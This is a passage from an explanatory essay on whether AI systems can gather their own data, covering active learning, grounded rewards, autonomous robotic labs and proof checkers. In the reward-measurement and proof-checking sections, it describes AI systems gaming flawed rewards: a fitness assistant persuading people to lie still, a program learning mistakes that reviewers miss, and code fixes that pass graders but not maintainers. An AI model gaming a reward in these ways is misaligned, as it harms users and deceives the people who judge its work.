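overshoots just after the jump and reaches about 1.18. This is the Gibbs phenomenon. Adding more waves moves the overshoot closer to the jump, but its height stays at about 1.18 whether there are ten waves or a thousand. The overshoot is an excellent guide to where the jump is and a bad guide to how high the signal goes.

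If the patterns in adversarial examples are artefacts of this kind, more pictures processed in the same way will only give the network more chances to learn them. But Buckner warns against assuming that they are artefacts just because people can't see them. Many birds have a colour receptor that humans lack, so plumage that looks drab to us may look vivid to them. Programs that predict how proteins fold may likewise depend on real patterns spread too widely across the molecule for anyone to grasp. Whether something counts as an artefact can also depend on what people want from it. J. J. Abrams, for example, deliberately filled a *Star Trek* film with lens flares, which he saw as part of the scene.

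Buckner suggests finding out which design choices produce which patterns, trying to change the world by acting on a pattern, and checking whether very different methods detect the same pattern. The last check has the same weakness as comparing thermometers that share a fault. Pictures that fool one network often fool others with different designs, but those networks have usually learned from similar photographs and labels in similar ways. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), by Ang Li and colleagues, compared more varied methods and found that the patterns were useful to networks trained on labels but much less useful to networks that learned from pictures in other ways, such as by filling in hidden parts. This makes it more likely that many of the patterns result partly from training on labels, though a pattern could be real and still be of little use for filling in a picture.

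## Can a learning system make its own observations?

In nearly every example so far, people prepared the data and a program learned from them. A program that chose what to observe, ran the experiment and recorded the result would do both jobs. If such programs exist, data may not depend on human preparation.

### How much can a program choose?

A program that learns from raw pixels or text does not choose its data. It may not need labels, since it can learn by filling in hidden parts of a picture, but somebody built the camera and pointed it. Most cameras record three bands of colour because human eyes have three kinds of colour receptor. Text is even less raw than pixels because, as ICLR Blogposts points out, someone had to write it.

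In *active learning*, the program chooses which cases people should label. Suppose a buyer assumes that mangoes become good at some point on the softness scale and stay good from there on, and wants to locate that point to within a thousandth of the scale. Tasting mangoes at random would take about 2,000 of them. A program that always asks about a mango in the middle of the remaining range needs only ten, because

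$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{10} = \tfrac{1}{1024}$$

But the program relies on the buyer's assumption. If mangoes are good only between 0.6 and 0.9, the program will pick one at 0.5, then 0.75, then 0.625, and close in on 0.6. It will never pick one softer than 0.75, so it will never detect that mushy mangoes are bad. Random tasting would have included about 200 mushy mangoes.

A program that can intervene can learn things it could not learn from labels alone. In an earlier example, a stallholder's prices predicted how sweet the mangoes were. If a program sets the prices at random instead, it will find that raising the price does not make a mango sweeter. People still decide what the program can change and what it records, so if it controls the prices but not the watering, it won't find out how watering affects sweetness.

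Designing a new instrument or category is harder to automate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked models to design new tests of AI, which requires deciding what to measure and how. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the designs useful. But they rated newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, while models from a year earlier were clearly below it. Models may therefore soon be able to do this work, at least by a standard that people set.

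### Learning from consequences

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025) gives the best-known argument for letting programs gather their own data. Silver and Sutton are pioneers of reinforcement learning, which trains a program through rewards. They argue that AI companies have nearly used up the human data good enough to improve a strong system, and that those data don't contain theorems and inventions that nobody has come up with yet. In their view, a program should therefore learn mainly from what happens when it acts, and it will produce better data as it improves and attempts harder tasks.

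Silver and Sutton also think that imitation preserves people's mistakes. A program trained on human reasoning from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem in terms of spirits, and one trained on reasoning from 300 years ago in terms of Newton's mechanics. People found better explanations by running experiments, and Silver and Sutton think programs must do the same. In a Heidelberg lecture reported by Physics World (2025), Silver said that giving a system the knowledge people already have "doesn't really answer the deepest question for AI", which is how it can learn to solve problems for itself.

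Whether a learning system can make its own observations depends largely on its reward. Developers often ask a person to judge a program's answer before anyone has acted on it. If an expert only reads a cake recipe and rates it, for instance, the program can never learn that a recipe the expert dislikes makes an excellent cake. Silver and Sutton would have somebody bake the cake, eat it and report how it tasted. They call this a *grounded* reward, and say that such rewards "arise from the environment itself".

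But most of their examples are measurements. A health assistant could use resting heart rate, sleep duration and activity. A language tutor could use exam results, but somebody has to write the exam. They also list many quantities in the world that could serve as rewards, and the first is cost, the label that caused the hospital software's errors. People decide that cost should stand for need, or that an exam should stand for knowing Spanish. NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*, about a talk by Sutton, explains that in reinforcement learning nobody tells the program which actions to take, but it "is given a certain set of rewards to pursue".

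Errors in a measurement matter more when a program is trying to maximise it. Suppose a fitness assistant tries 100 exercise plans and keeps the one with the highest recorded benefit. The recorded benefit $r$ is the real benefit $q$ plus an error $m$. If $q$ and $m$ are independent, follow bell curves and average zero, then the expected real benefit of a plan with a recorded benefit of $r$ is

$$\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_m^2}\; r$$

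where $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_m$ are the standard deviations of the benefit and the error. If both are 1, the winning plan will score about 3.5 on average, and half of that will be error. Trying a million plans would produce a higher score, but half of it would still be error. The problem is worse if the program can affect the error directly. A wristband that infers sleep from stillness could reward an assistant for persuading people to lie awake without moving.

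Silver and Sutton offer a partial answer, in which a user could say "improve my fitness" and a neural network would turn signals such as heart rate and steps into a reward. If the user became dissatisfied, the network would change how it combined those signals. They hope that a little human feedback could guide a great deal of independent learning, but admit they can't guarantee that the system would get the goal right. The user's satisfaction is also a measurement, and people can be satisfied with an exercise plan that doesn't improve their fitness.

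Still, the difference between judging the recipe and tasting the cake matters. Whoever writes the question "How did it taste?" decides what to measure but doesn't control the answer, so the program can learn something that nobody knew when they set up the reward.

### Thirty-six thousand mixtures

In 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected the language model GPT-5 to a laboratory run by robots. They wanted to make protein more cheaply by *cell-free synthesis*, which uses the protein-making machinery of cells in a mixture without living cells. GPT-5 proposed mixtures, and the robots prepared them, kept them warm and measured how brightly they glowed. GPT-5 then analysed the results and proposed the next round. The system tested more than 36,000 mixtures over six rounds, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 lowers protein synthesis cost*.

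Shetty, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, reports that the cost per gram of protein fell by 40 percent compared with the best earlier method, while the yield per litre rose by 27 percent. Since

$$\text{cost per gram} = \frac{\text{cost per litre}}{\text{grams per litre}}$$

the cost per litre must have changed by a factor of 0.60 × 1.27, or about 0.76. If both figures describe the same mixture, it was about 24 percent cheaper to make, and the rest of the saving came from getting more protein out of it.

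GPT-5 made many choices that a scientist would normally make, including what to try next and how to interpret the results. Ginkgo Bioworks says that GPT-5 had internet access and a computer with data analysis packages. But the companies chose the goal and supplied the instruments. R&D World notes that the test protein was a form of green fluorescent protein. Its glow makes it easy to measure, but the best mixture for making it may not be the best for making a medicinal protein. Someone also has to know how much glow corresponds to a gram of the protein, a calibration problem like the one thermometer makers faced.

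At the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, robots mix and bake powders to make new materials, then scan them with X-rays. An AI agent interprets the results and proposes further experiments, while people set the direction of the research. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) reports that students get a message at night when a rack jams, and that the team once had to attach a fake finger to a machine so the robots could start it.

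In 2023 the A-Lab's researchers reported that its robots had made dozens of new materials in a matter of days. They later corrected the paper, after outsiders questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims. Running the robots for longer would not have settled whether the materials were new, because someone has to decide how different a new material must be from known ones and then make the comparison.

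Other laboratories let programs do more of the setup. DeepTech's *多伦多大学团队提出“自建实验室”* (2026) describes a University of Toronto project in which AI works out what equipment an experiment needs and builds the procedure, so scientists only need to say what they want to study. At Duke University, a model recommended settings for growing very thin semiconductors, and the material grew on the first attempt. Students had expected months of trials, partly because published recipes often depend on one laboratory's furnace and habits. In *一个材料科学家，敢把实验室交给AI*, the lead researcher, Wang Haozhe, told 孙 (2026) that people still mattered too much for him to call the process a fully closed loop.

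### A verdict on every attempt

Programs depend least on human preparation in mathematics. In 2026 AI systems solved open problems whose solutions were in no training set, because nobody had found them. The best known is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *OpenAI chief scientist thinks ‘perplexity’ might be the key* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the proof alarmed many people in the AI industry that November. *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) notes that OpenAI's new results in August had come with proofs that others could check independently.

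A *proof checker* is a program that tests whether every line of a proof follows from earlier lines by a permitted rule. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, one can write

$$a = 2j, \quad b = 2k, \quad a + b = 2(j + k)$$

If the last line had $2jk$ instead, the checker would reject it. The checker doesn't need an existing proof of the theorem, so it can check an attempt at a problem that nobody has solved. Each attempt, together with the checker's result, is a new training example. A learning program can make thousands of attempts, train on those that pass and move on to harder problems.

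Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned this way. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians and, according to Silver and Sutton, generated a hundred million more using a proof checker, about a thousand for every human proof.

The checker has to be extremely reliable because most attempts at hard problems fail. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 attempts are correct, and a human reviewer judges any attempt rightly 99 percent of the time. The reviewer will accept 99 correct proofs and 999 wrong ones, so only

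$$\frac{99}{99 + 999} \approx 0.09$$

of the accepted proofs will be correct. A program trained on them would learn mostly from mistakes, and might get better at writing the kind of mistake that reviewers miss. A sound checker accepts no wrong proofs, however many the program tries.

People still choose the axioms and rules and translate the problem into formal language. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If the formal definition of "prime" mistakenly included all odd numbers, the conjecture would be trivial, since every even number above 2 is 1 plus an odd number. The checker would accept the proof, but the proof would not establish Goldbach's conjecture. Once the definitions are right, though, nobody has to prepare each new case.

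Few other fields have anything like a proof checker. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* contrasts fields where people can verify ideas by computation alone with biology, where experiments take time and money. Ginkgo's laboratory tested its 36,000 mixtures in about six months. At that rate, testing as many mixtures as AlphaProof generated proofs would take some 1,400 years. More robots would speed up testing, but they wouldn't shorten the time a patient takes to respond to a drug. Silver and Sutton expect such delays to limit how fast AI can improve itself.

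Even computer code is harder to judge than a proof. A program can run code and check whether it passes some tests, but the tests may omit things people care about. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) says that on a well-known set of software repair tasks, the software's maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept.

### Work that is hard to mark

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. The gap may exist because programs get far more practice where reliable verdicts are easy to get, as they are from the proof checker.

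There is good evidence for a gap, but it is harder to show that the gap is growing. METR's models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. OpenAI has said that its models do worse on work from employees than on METR's original tasks, which are easier to check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares estimates of the longest tasks that models can complete 80 percent of the time. The estimates based on benchmarks were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for real work inside the company, and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam adds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend would predict. But employees may give better models harder or messier work, which would hide some of the improvement.

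METR's ratings, however, suggest that models have improved at designing tests, which is an open-ended task. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Showing that two kinds of performance are diverging requires measuring both, and open-ended work is hard to score, which is partly why it is hard to train on. Kapoor and colleagues may well be right, but they have better evidence that a gap exists than that it is growing.

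Reed thinks the data needed for many tasks do not exist yet, and will exist only once people use AI systems in the world. "There is no Github for closing a Series B", he writes, meaning that programmers keep public records of their work but people raising money for a company do not. There is plenty of advice about such tasks, but learning from it is like learning chess from commentary instead of games. A more efficient learner would not help, because even one that needs a thousand times fewer examples still needs some. Reed doubts that simulation would help either, because nobody knows in advance how millions of customers will react to something new.

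Data can also be "missing" because the events they would record have not happened, as with purchases of a product that has never been on sale. Reed's argument seems right about such cases, but it is too strong as a general claim. People manage their first negotiation without having practised that exact one, and programs have proved theorems without an example of the solution. The argument works best where success depends on what other people will choose to do, because then no rule or calculation can determine whether something succeeds.

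Learning through use also has drawbacks. ICLR Blogposts imagines a company that trains its customer service program on real customers, who are harmed by its mistakes. The records may be harder to interpret, because a program's actions change what it later observes, as may have happened with the hospital software.

### Who does the preparing?

Someone who thinks data are always prepared can reply that automated measurement is still measurement. GPT-5 and the robots produced a number from a glowing liquid by using an instrument, a scale and a rule for converting light readings into amounts of protein, as a scientist would have done. If so, the remaining dispute is about who prepares the data.

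This reply is right about laboratories, but accepting it means giving up the claim by Högberg and colleagues that every ground truth is a human construction. If a program can choose the categories and build the instrument, its records will still be constructed, but not by a human. The reply also becomes trivial if "preparation" covers everything that happens before a record exists, since nobody has denied that light must strike an eye before anyone sees a mango.

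The reply applies less well to proof checking, because checking a proof does not involve measuring anything or calibrating a scale. People chose the rules, but the rules then determine which proofs pass.

For other kinds of data, who made each choice still matters because it affects who can find a mistake. If the instrument that measures the glow in Ginkgo's laboratory reads 10 percent high, the protein will seem about 9 percent cheaper than it is, and testing another 36,000 mixtures will not reveal the error. GPT-5 could discover the error by measuring the protein another way, but it would need a second instrument and a reason to check the first.
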